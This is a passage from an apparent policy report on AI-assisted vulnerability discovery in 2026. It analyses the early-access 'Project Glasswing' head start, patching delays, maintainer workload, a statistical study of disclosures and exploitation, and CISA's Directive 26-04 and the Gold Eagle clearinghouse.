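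These results differ mostly because the sources count different things. Rapid7 looked at new exploitation in a single quarter, while CISA's catalogue includes flaws that were already old when the agency started it in 2021. A flaw also enters a list only after someone notices an attack, which can be long after the attack began. When planning a head start, it is safest to assume that defenders have days to patch a dangerous flaw in a system exposed to the internet. But a late patch is still worth installing, because the delay before exploitation is often long. A hospital that patches on day 60 is too late for the fastest attackers but ahead of more than half of the cases on VulnCheck's list.

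As far as anyone knows, attackers never use most flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026, or 1.4 for every 100 CVEs, compared with 1.9 a year earlier. This ratio of two totals doesn't measure the chance that attackers will ever use a particular flaw, and it can fall simply because people publish more CVEs.

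The share was about the same, 1.3%, for flaws that researchers had found with AI tools (14 of 1,061). It was lower for CVEs credited to Anthropic, at 0.5% (2 of 442). Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. It does suggest that most of these flaws are currently of little use to attackers. However, many of these CVEs have been public for only a few months, and the count excludes flaws that Anthropic hasn't disclosed. A successful head start would also produce a low share, because defenders would have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

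### How quickly organizations install patches

Organizations patch flaws much more slowly than the fastest attackers exploit them. CyberScoop reported that the more than 13,000 organizations in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so AI probably didn't cause these changes.

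Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, offers the explanation that IT departments were working as quickly as before but had far more to do. Qualys, a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. The median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at 9 days, but the number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Twenty-eight days after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of cases were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of repair soon. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can close the gap. Qualys sells tools for this, but judging by these figures, asking the same people to work faster probably won't be enough.

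*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports even longer times from the credit-rating company Moody's, with a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to have exploited and 107 days for others. The data are from February, before Glasswing began. If the 107-day median still holds, a patch a maintainer publishes two weeks into a head start would reach the median organization around day 121. Few of the fixes in the worked example would therefore protect most users within 90 days.

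AI can help install a patch by listing which machines run the affected software, testing the update on a copy of the system and preparing the change. But someone still has to approve restarting a hospital's records system, and some medical and industrial equipment can't be patched for months. A flaw in a library such as wolfSSL adds another step, because each device maker has to put the repaired version into its own product before its customers have anything to install.

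The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much damage a delay in this last step can cause. On 14 March, Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in the Windows file-sharing system. The NSA had written an exploit for the flaw and lost control of it. It had reportedly warned Microsoft. A month after the patch, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 12 May, criminals released WannaCry, a worm that used the exploit to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It encrypted files and demanded payment on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments.

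Most of the machines that WannaCry infected ran versions of Windows for which a patch had been available for 59 days. Owners of Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting, generally had no patch until after the attack began. Largely by luck, a researcher slowed the worm by registering a web address that it looked up before running, which made new copies shut themselves down.

Defenders can't expect a much better start than they had with WannaCry. The software's maker knew the exact flaw, its patch worked, and users had 59 days to install it before the attack. That is longer than Verizon's 43-day median but four weeks shorter than the median in the Moody's report. A worm can do serious harm even to an organization that has patched nearly everything, since one unpatched computer may let it in.

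### The load on maintainers

Much of the repair work falls on open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Slower reporting gives them time to write good patches but uses up the head start. VulnCheck wrote in June that security teams at commercial software makers were also telling it they had too many reports.

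Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, said on 6 November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen of the first 34 weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still needed a decision. Curl may be an unusually hard target, because people have examined its code for years. But if each report takes two hours to check, 45 reports take more than two working weeks, whether or not they lead to a fix. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that backlogs have forced some bug-reporting programs, including curl's, to close.

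Anthropic's outside reviewers try to reduce this load by removing false reports before maintainers see them. The company also supports Alpha-Omega's work to help maintainers sort the remaining reports, and backs two efforts to coordinate repairs, Akrites and the US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Paying for review helps but can't solve the problem alone. In the worked example, instant review produced 676 reports, and maintainers still had about 500 left to fix after 90 days.

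Anthropic is now trying to do more of the maintainers' work for them. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes its OSS Scanner, launched in October, which scans projects that sign up and sends their maintainers reports with proposed fixes. Reviewing a good patch usually takes less time than writing one, but a bad patch can take longer because the maintainer has to work out what is wrong with it before starting again. Maintainers also still have to check the findings themselves. The service is free and voluntary, so overloaded projects can stay out, but they may be the ones that need help most.

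The other main remedy is to choose which flaws to fix first. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of vulnerabilities. The Microsoft researchers recommend ranking flaws by how likely attackers are to exploit them, whether attackers can reach the affected system, and how much damage could follow. A severity score alone doesn't contain this information. A critical flaw on a machine with no outside connection can often wait, while a less severe one in the software that controls remote logins may need fixing right away. CISA's latest directive uses similar criteria and sets deadlines as short as three days for the most dangerous cases.

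Some organizations already patch likely targets before CISA lists them. Abbasi reports that they closed 63.7 million cases this way in 2025, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of cases grew faster, so the share closed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Ranking flaws probably offers the largest gain during a short head start, because an organization that can fix only 20 in two weeks can at least choose the 20 that matter most. But the rankings rely on past attacks. Attackers have ignored many flaws because writing a reliable exploit took too much skilled work. A model that can write exploits with little skilled help could make some of those flaws worth attacking, and a ranking based on last year's attacks would put them near the bottom.

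## What Project Glasswing's head start achieved

Anthropic's ledger omits flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products, but many of these flaws appear in public CVE records. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used those records to estimate the effect of access to Mythos Preview. He found that partners published more than twice as many flaws as they would have without it, with no measurable increase in the number that attackers exploited. The increase in disclosures is hard to doubt, but only part of it can be credited to the head start. The result about attackers depends on a small number of cases.

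### The firms and the method

Mosk collected 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. All but 720 have CVE numbers, and those 720 appear only in China's national vulnerability database. He matched each flaw to the firms whose products it affects and looked up when attackers were first known to have used it. The firms with access are Anthropic, its eleven launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. He compared these 13 with three other groups:

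- 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to router makers such as Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none could join Glasswing at any point. This is the main comparison group.
- Nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars. They add only 10 vulnerabilities and leave the results almost unchanged.
- 26 large firms from other countries, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, that weren't launch partners. Mosk stops this comparison in May 2026, because some of them may have gained access when Glasswing expanded in June.

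The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose a partner's disclosures rise from 20 a month to 50, while a comparison firm's rise from 4 to 5. The partner's count grew 2.5 times and the other firm's 1.25 times, so the method credits access with a doubling. Mosk applied it to the six months before the launch and the six months after, from October 2025 to September 2026:

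$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,(\text{Glasswing}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$N_{it}$ is the number of flaws published in month $t$ in firm $i$'s products. $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between firms, $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affected every firm in a given month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. The product in parentheses equals one for a partner that has access and zero otherwise, so $\beta$ measures the partners' extra growth. The logarithm puts the comparison in percentage terms, which matters because the average partner had 29 flaws a month before the launch and the average Chinese firm had fewer than one.

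The estimate is right only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

### The increase in published flaws

Mosk estimated $\beta$ at 0.784. Since $e^{0.784}$ is about 2.19, partners' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to Chinese firms, or about 36 more disclosures per firm per month. The increase was larger for high-impact flaws, which can do the most damage to a system or its data.

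| Type of flaw | Increase relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| All | 119% |
| High-impact | 151% |
| Usable over a network without a login | 111% |
| Complex flaws that no automatic test can confirm | 105% |
| Memory errors | 90% |
| Present in many versions of a product | 79% |

Partners' disclosures of complex flaws, such as a missing check on who may open a file, increased at least as much as their disclosures of memory errors. AI finds memory errors most easily, because a crash confirms that the flaw is real, so this suggests that the extra disclosures went beyond the easiest finds.

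Partners don't seem to have been clearing out old reports either. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months didn't change. But a company might not reserve a number until its fix is ready, so 22 days isn't necessarily how long a repair took.

The figure of 36 understates the total increase because Mosk's main estimate gives every firm equal weight, while Google and Microsoft alone accounted for two-thirds of the partners' disclosed flaws from June to September. The average partner went from 29 disclosed flaws a month to 116. In Mosk's alternative estimate, which gives large firms more weight, the partners' disclosures roughly tripled relative to those of Chinese firms.

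The firms' own security teams found about 4 flaws per firm per month before they had access and 32 afterwards. This increase is the most direct evidence that the model helped, but it accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Another 42% or so came from outside finders, who went from 18 flaws per firm per month to 54, and the rest have no recorded finder. Some outside finders could use Mythos Preview because they worked for Anthropic or another partner. Independent researchers didn't have access, so their additional findings must have come from other tools or more effort.

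### How much came from early access

Several checks support a real increase. Mosk found no effect when he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier. The estimate stayed between about 100% and 140% when he left out any one partner, and fell to about 90% when he used only the 27 Chinese technology firms he had identified by name. Estimating the effect separately for each of the 13 firms gave a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 240%.

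The partners Anthropic chose were large firms with good security teams, and they may have been adopting AI faster than other firms anyway. In a longer comparison going back to January 2024, partners' disclosures were already growing by about 1.9% a month relative to those of Chinese firms. Allowing for this trend lowers the estimated effect to about 99%.

The Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's ordinary models, including Opus 4.6, released in February. When Mosk separated the effects of the two models, the effect of Mythos Preview fell to about 63%, and another 57% dated from the release of Opus 4.6. This split probably overstates the effect of Opus, since it counts March as a month before Mythos Preview although several partners were already using it. Mozilla's experience also suggests that the stronger model mattered. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws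 in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Public releases are a bigger problem for measuring the head start. From 9 June, except during the weeks of export controls, a company in Germany could use Fable 5 while a company in China couldn't. By summer, when the gap was widest, the comparison with Chinese firms therefore mostly measured access to American AI in general.

The comparison with the 26 large firms avoids this problem because it ends in May. In that comparison, the partners' extra growth was about 40%, though this estimate is much more uncertain. It is close to the result against Chinese firms for the same period, which was 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second. The difference between 40% and 120% therefore probably reflects timing more than the choice of comparison group.

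The head start's effect on disclosures probably lies between the 40% and 120% figures. The 40% leaves out flaws that partners found in the spring and published in the summer, while the 120% includes flaws that they would have found with public models.

Mosk's group of 26 firms without access includes at least one that had it. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find the 2,000 bugs mentioned earlier. Misclassifying a firm this way would normally make the effect of access look too small, but here it may make the effect look too large, because Cloudflare had no published CVEs in April or May. Most of its bugs were presumably in online services that it could fix without customers installing anything. Companies often don't publish CVEs for such bugs, so counts of disclosed flaws can miss a great deal of repair work.

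China's disclosure rules could also distort the comparison. Chinese companies must report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and researchers can't publish details before a fix is available. If officials had started holding back reports in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. Instead, the number of flaws that Chinese companies published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and the number published through independent organizations rose from 99 to 123. Mosk acknowledges that public data can't rule out flaws that China kept entirely secret.

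VulDB, an independent organization that issues many CVE numbers for Chinese products, issued 172 in April but only 18 in July. The drop may make the partners' lead look too small in April and too large in early summer.

### Whether repair slowed

More discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who write patches. Mosk checked this with data from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes outside researchers' findings to software companies and records when each fix comes out. Partners released fixes slightly faster, if anything, after the launch, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that maintain versions of Linux also passed on fixes for partners' flaws as quickly as before, in a median of one day.

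This doesn't contradict the backlog at volunteer open-source projects, since large companies can pay people to write patches. The Zero Day Initiative data also cover just 658 flaws, all reported from outside the companies. A company could keep up with those while falling behind on the flaws it found itself. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. The difference in the number of organizations explains part of that gap, but there could still be a large backlog of unpublished flaws.

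Mosk also can't see whether customers installed the patches. At Verizon's median of 43 days, a typical organization would install a patch released in mid-May in late June, after the public release of Fable 5.

### Why the exploited share fell

Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, so doubling disclosures could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of partners' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the share for Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws didn't measurably change.

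Both can be true because the share of flaws exploited depends on how many are published. Before and after the launch, about 6.5 of the flaws that partners published each month were exploited within three months. At 380 disclosures a month, that is 1.7%. If disclosures rise to 830 and attackers still use 6.5 of them, the share falls to 0.8%, but customers face the same number of attacks.

Nearly all of the fall was in zero-days, which Mosk defines as flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication. People often discover a zero-day by catching an attack that uses it. When a company finds a flaw by scanning its own code, usually no attacker is known to have used it. Adding hundreds of flaws found by scanning to the records therefore lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically.

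If early access had stopped attacks that were about to happen, the number of zero-days should have fallen too. Mosk found no clear fall, but six months may be too short to see one. Partners have only about four zero-days a month, and before the launch attackers had probably already developed many of those they used after April. In the abstract of his paper, Mosk credits AI with helping defenders fix flaws before attackers exploited them, but in the body he more cautiously calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established".

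That caution is justified because evidence of attacks on Chinese products appears a median of 175 days after a flaw is published, while the median for partners' products is the day of publication. The Chinese group therefore had only eight flaws with known exploitation within three months. Measured against the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the exploited share fell by a similar proportion over three months, but the fall over one month wasn't statistically significant.

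The finding that the number of exploited flaws didn't change is weaker still, because it covers only flaws published through May. The 95% range for the change runs from a fall of 68% to a rise of 38% for flaws exploited within three months, and from a fall of 54% to a rise of about 160% for those exploited within one month. The one-month range therefore includes a doubling of attacks, although Mosk writes that these counts rule one out. One month is also the period that matters most to a hospital deciding how quickly to patch.

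The number of partners' flaws with publicly available exploit code also rose by about 65% relative to the large non-Chinese firms, which gave attackers more to work with. The new flaws scored as high as the old ones on a widely used system that predicts how likely attackers are to use each flaw. Attackers may have had more flaws than they had time to use. If so, AI tools that save them time could raise the number of attacks later.

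### What outside researchers did

Many companies pay outside researchers to report flaws through bug bounty programs. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who were credited with finding a flaw in 2024, and measured the share of their work that year that was on partners' code. After the launch, those who had worked only on partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were just as likely as before to be active in a given month.

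The 57% drop is small in absolute terms. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on partners' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw per person every two years, or around 40 fewer a month across the group. Meanwhile, outside reports to the 13 partners rose by roughly 470 a month, mostly because of people who had no credited finding in 2024. Partners therefore got more outside help overall, even though some of their regular researchers went elsewhere.

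The newcomers were part of a wider increase in the number of people finding flaws. A November 2026 survey of AI in vulnerability research, also titled *SoK*, counted 2.6 times as many different people and teams credited with finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. It suggests that public and open-weight models have made this work possible for people without a track record.

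Mosk attributes the move to partners' AI leaving less for outsiders to find. That is plausible, and it would mean that the researchers who moved gave some protection to firms without access. However, these researchers were already reporting gradually fewer flaws in partners' code during 2025. Bug bounty programs also changed. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes new prices for flaws in Google's Android and Chrome. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites stricter rules at the bounty platform HackerOne and deposits for submissions at another, Cantina. A researcher could leave Google's code because it paid less, whether or not Google had Mythos Preview.

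### Other counts of flaws and attacks

Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reported a similar surge in July. It tracks high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Oracle, Samsung and Mozilla. In an update, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before Mythos Preview was announced was about 490. These figures have no comparison group, and Epoch AI notes that greater interest in finding bugs may explain part of the rise.

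The monthly totals for all organizations, from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), show how much of the growth came later.

| Month in 2026 | All CVEs | High or critical | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 4,417 | 1,905 | Opus 4.6 released |
| March | 5,923 | 2,926 | Some partners using Mythos Preview |
| April | 5,649 | 2,561 | Glasswing announced |
| May | 6,824 | 3,247 | |
| June | 7,815 | 4,125 | Glasswing expanded; Fable 5 released |
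| July | 9,756 | 5,421 | GPT-5.6 released |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 | GLM-5.3's weights released |
| September | 14,922 | 7,748 | GPT-6 Astra released |
| October | 17,001 | 8,492 | |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 | Fable 5.2 released |

Disclosures grew fastest after capable models became public, so early access can't explain most of this growth. Some of it isn't due to AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, more organizations can now issue CVE numbers.

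The total hardly grew in November, and the number of severe flaws fell by 6%. In October, researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, had predicted that the surge would level off once AI had worked through old code (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). One month isn't enough to show that the surge has begun to level off, especially since almost 1,500 of November's flaws didn't yet have a severity rating.

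The same article shows that attackers exploited a falling share of Microsoft's flaws. The company published about 100 flaws a month before June and 1,415 in October, but attackers had exploited only one of October's. Across all companies, published CVEs rose by 105% in a year while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by 37%, so attackers were using more flaws but a smaller share of the total.

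Counts of exploited flaws differ considerably. VulnCheck found about 200 that attackers used within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as its figures for 2024 and 2025. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*), a monthly pace about two-thirds higher.

Google attributed the increase to attackers quickly turning published flaws into exploits, rather than to more zero-days. For example, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that became public in February. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven days. Mosk's study can't show whether such attacks were getting faster, because only five of the partners' flaws from the launch period were first exploited after publication and within 90 days.

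### The first 30 days

The first 30 days are hard to isolate because April was already the second month for partners that started in March. Mosk estimates that, compared with February and with Chinese firms, partners' disclosures were 43% higher in the month before their official access began, 27% higher in the first month of access, 68% higher in the second, and 62% to 189% higher in later months. The early estimates are too uncertain to show a definite effect, since differences just as large before anyone had access weren't statistically significant.

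The average monthly counts for individual firms show how uneven the start was.

| Firm | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| IBM | 48 | 49 | 244 |
| Apple | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Cisco | 28 | 30 | 75 |
| Linux Foundation | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 28 | 67 | 719 |

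Google's count nearly quadrupled in the first two months, while Apple's and Cisco's barely changed. Across all partners, about 660 of the roughly 6,900 additional disclosures through September came in April and May. That is about a tenth, so April's share was probably around a twentieth.

Partners found flaws much faster than they published them. Anthropic reported that after one month most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The company called disclosures a "lagging indicator" for this reason. A 30-day head start can therefore be enough to find many flaws, but in this case most of the published repairs came later. Any repairs that partners made in the first month without publishing a CVE would raise that month's total by an unknown amount.

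### Firms without access

Mosk compares Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese and Russian companies to a privately imposed export control. Chinese firms' disclosures still rose by about 23% after the launch, though the firms had weaker tools. On ExploitBench, China's GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. Chinese firms couldn't use either of the higher-scoring models.

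This gap also affects people outside China. Most of the flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited were in routers and cameras, which criminals take over in large numbers and use together. People in other countries also buy these devices, and even someone who doesn't own one can be attacked with them. Excluding the devices' makers keeps Mythos Preview away from companies that might pass it to the Chinese government, but it also leaves more flaws in equipment that can be used against everyone else.

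Outside China and Russia, the difference between partners and other firms is less clear. Oracle had more published flaws than any launch partner from June to September. It may have had access by then, or may have done much of the work with public models. The Linux Foundation had access from the start, but its count of published flaws hardly changed.

Chinese firms have had a much stronger model since GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August. Mosk's comparison of disclosures ends in September, too early to show whether those firms are catching up. If they are, their disclosures should rise faster than the partners' over the following months, as they find and publish flaws that Mythos Preview might have found in April.

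## What government agencies can do with notice

Glasswing's partners used most of their head start on software they control. Government agencies write little of the software that hospitals, banks and utilities run, so their options when they get notice of a new model depend on whom they can order to act and whom they are allowed to tell.

### What CISA can order and what it can only advise

CISA can give binding orders only to civilian federal agencies. Federal law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, which those agencies must follow, as CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains. The directives don't apply to national security systems, certain military and intelligence systems, private companies, or state and local governments.

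CISA can order agencies to disconnect equipment as well as patch it. In January 2024, when attackers were using flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products, CISA gave agencies about two days to take every affected device off their networks. Disconnecting a system protects it even before a patch exists, but employees can't use the system while it is offline.

Apart from the federal deadlines, the times in this table are rough estimates.

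| Action | Who has to comply | Time needed | Possible before anyone knows of a specific flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order patches | Civilian federal agencies | 3 to 14 days for the most dangerous flaws | No |
| Order systems off the internet | Civilian federal agencies | About 2 days | Yes |
| Warn a software maker privately | Nobody | Hours to send, often weeks to patch | No |
| Publish detection advice | Nobody | Days | Partly |
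| Put incident teams on call | CISA's own staff | Days | Yes |
| Arrange tools for small operators | Nobody | Weeks or months, unless contracts already exist | Yes |

Detection advice describes what an attack looks like in an organization's logs, such as an office computer that suddenly starts copying password files. It is most useful to operators that can't patch yet. There are usually no real attacks to learn from before a model's release, but if officials had early access to the model as well as a warning, they could run it against a test network and record the traces it leaves.

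Small operators need the most preparation. A rural hospital can't sign a contract, train someone and connect a new scanning tool in two weeks. But if it has already enrolled in CISA's free scanning service, it can quickly find out which of its internet-facing machines have known flaws.

### Section 2 of the executive order

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers the government's access to new models. Section 2 is about defenses, and in the White House text it has six tasks. The last has a deadline of 60 days and the others 30:

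- The committee that oversees national security systems must prioritize their defense.
- The Secretary of War must do the same for the department's own systems.
- CISA must issue directives and guidance for civilian agencies, expand services that use AI for defense, and help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools. The tools can include covered frontier models, and the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of recipients.
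- The Treasury must form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the AI industry and infrastructure operators, whose participation is voluntary.
- The White House budget office must look for existing grant money that could go to people developing AI tools that find vulnerabilities.
- The government's personnel office must expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment program for technologists.

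CISA issued its main directive on 10 June, eight days after the order. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the announcement of the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

The order is weakest on small operators. It requires CISA to "facilitate access" to tools for them but provides no new money for this, and the grant search is for developers of detection tools. A local utility that receives a longer list of flaws still has to pay someone to fix them.

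The deadlines also ran only once, from 2 June. Nothing in section 2 restarts when the NSA receives the next covered frontier model, so officials would have to decide on their own to prepare for a particular release.

### The deadlines in Directive 26-04

Binding Operational Directive 26-04 replaces fixed patching schedules with four questions about each flaw on each machine:

1. Can people reach the machine from the public internet?
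2. Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Does a successful attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

The answers determine the deadline. InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*, a federal contractor's guide, reproduces all 16 combinations, which reduce to four groups.

| Deadline | Flaws it applies to |
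|---|---|
| 3 days | At least three of the four: exposed, exploited, automatable, total control |
| 14 days | Other exploited flaws; unexploited flaws on exposed machines that are either automatable or give total control |
| 60 days | Unexploited flaws that are only exposed; unexploited, automatable flaws on machines that aren't exposed |
| Next major upgrade | Everything else |

If a researcher finds a flaw in an agency's public web server that would let an automated attack take total control, the agency has three days to fix it, even if nobody has used the flaw yet. Taking the server off the internet extends the deadline to 60 days. When notice is short, an agency could therefore disconnect a few machines so that staff have time to patch the ones that have to stay online.

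When attackers already use a flaw that gives total control and is also exposed or automatable, the agency must also investigate whether someone broke in before the patch, since patching doesn't remove an intruder. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarizes the recommended schedule. Staff identify affected systems within two hours of CISA listing the flaw, then save the contents of a machine's memory before patching, because switching the machine off would erase them. They finish a report within 72 hours.

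The three-day deadline is short compared with the 43-day median in Verizon's data, but it applies to few flaws. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, CISA found that only 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said CISA had avoided a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet.

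That 1% will probably grow. CISA publishes its answers to the second, third and fourth questions for every CVE, and a more capable model could change the answer to the third. Once attackers can automate an attack that gives total control of an exposed machine, the deadline falls from 14 days to three. CISA could use early access to a new model to check which existing flaws the model would let attackers exploit automatically, then revise its answers before the release. This would be one of the most valuable uses of 30 days' notice, because agencies already have to follow the resulting deadlines and anyone else can use the published answers.

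The directive has gaps where a new model could do the most harm. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't listed. The firm also calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". That seems too harsh for the 1%, but a three-day patching deadline can't help until a patch exists.

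Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the new timelines. That was eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by then anyone could download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Earlier directives already required agencies to fix flaws known to have been exploited. The stricter rule for flaws that nobody has exploited yet is the most relevant to a head start, but agencies didn't have to meet it until this head start was over.

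The directive also affects organizations outside the government. Cloud companies that serve federal agencies must adopt new rules for handling vulnerabilities by the same date. FedRAMP, the program that approves those companies, had planned to require this from June 2027, with a grace period until 2028. For other organizations, the directive is advice. The day after its release, WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)* (2026) passed it on to water utilities. A utility with one IT employee may not meet the three-day deadline, but it can use the four questions to decide what that employee should fix first.

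### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is part of the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and from Homeland Security through CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that takes in reports. The institute also hosts VINCE, the system CISA already used for coordinated disclosure.

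A report goes through five stages:

1. **Intake.** An AI developer, company or researcher submits flaws found with AI. CISA asks people with ordinary vulnerability reports to keep using VINCE, which also accepts anonymous ones.
2. **Validation and removal of duplicates.** Gold Eagle checks that each flaw is real and merges reports of the same one.
3. **Ranking.** A White House official said that engineers from government and industry decide together which flaws to fix first.
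4. **Disclosure.** Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains that reports meeting CISA's disclosure requirements open a case in VINCE, where the finder and the software's maker can work on a fix.
5. **Distribution.** Information about the flaw and its fix goes to software makers, system operators, federal agencies and infrastructure companies.

The government's description of Gold Eagle changed over the summer. In July, Cybersecurity Dive reported that VINCE was the core of Gold Eagle and that anyone could use it to report a flaw to the program. By mid-August, CISA described Gold Eagle as an additional tool that sorts large numbers of AI-generated reports before they reach VINCE. The August version is more modest and probably more useful, because it deals with a specific bottleneck.

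Removing duplicate reports could save maintainers a lot of time. Suppose three companies scan the same library and each files separate reports on the same 20 flaws. At two hours per report, the maintainer spends 120 hours reading them, or 40 if someone merges the duplicates first.

Gold Eagle is also meant to keep companies from scanning the same software as each other. This would save money, but two searches with the same model may find different flaws, so having only one company scan each program could leave some undiscovered. Companies would also have to tell the government in advance what they plan to scan.

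The ranking stage is harder to assess. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) promised "prioritized and actionable" information but gave no criteria. The questions in Directive 26-04 would be an obvious starting point, but not all of them fit. A newly found flaw usually isn't in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and whether a machine is exposed depends on its owner. Gold Eagle would have to rely more on how easily attackers could automate an attack, how much control it would give them, and how many important systems run the software.

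### The doubts about Gold Eagle

The White House claimed in July that Gold Eagle could receive and patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before." Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the promises were overblown but saw some value in helping organizations decide what to fix first. Their skepticism is reasonable because Gold Eagle can speed up sorting and reporting but can't order a maintainer to write a patch or a hospital to install one.

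The government's clearinghouse also has competitors. Cybersecurity Dive points to Akrites, the Linux Foundation's program, and Athena, which the security company Chainguard started with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others. If the three clearinghouses don't compare records, they could create the duplicates they are supposed to remove. The government has an advantage because it can tie a finding to a binding deadline for federal agencies.

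Companies may hesitate to tell the government about flaws they haven't fixed. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said there was little detail about how the law would protect companies that report voluntarily. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which limits companies' liability for sharing information about threats and defenses and includes antitrust and confidentiality protections.

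Congress extended the act in February 2026, but only until 30 September, and the administration asked for ten more years. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), another Wiley Rein alert, advises that participants have to rely on contracts or government policies whenever the act lapses. A company's lawyers may need more than 30 days' notice to negotiate those contracts.

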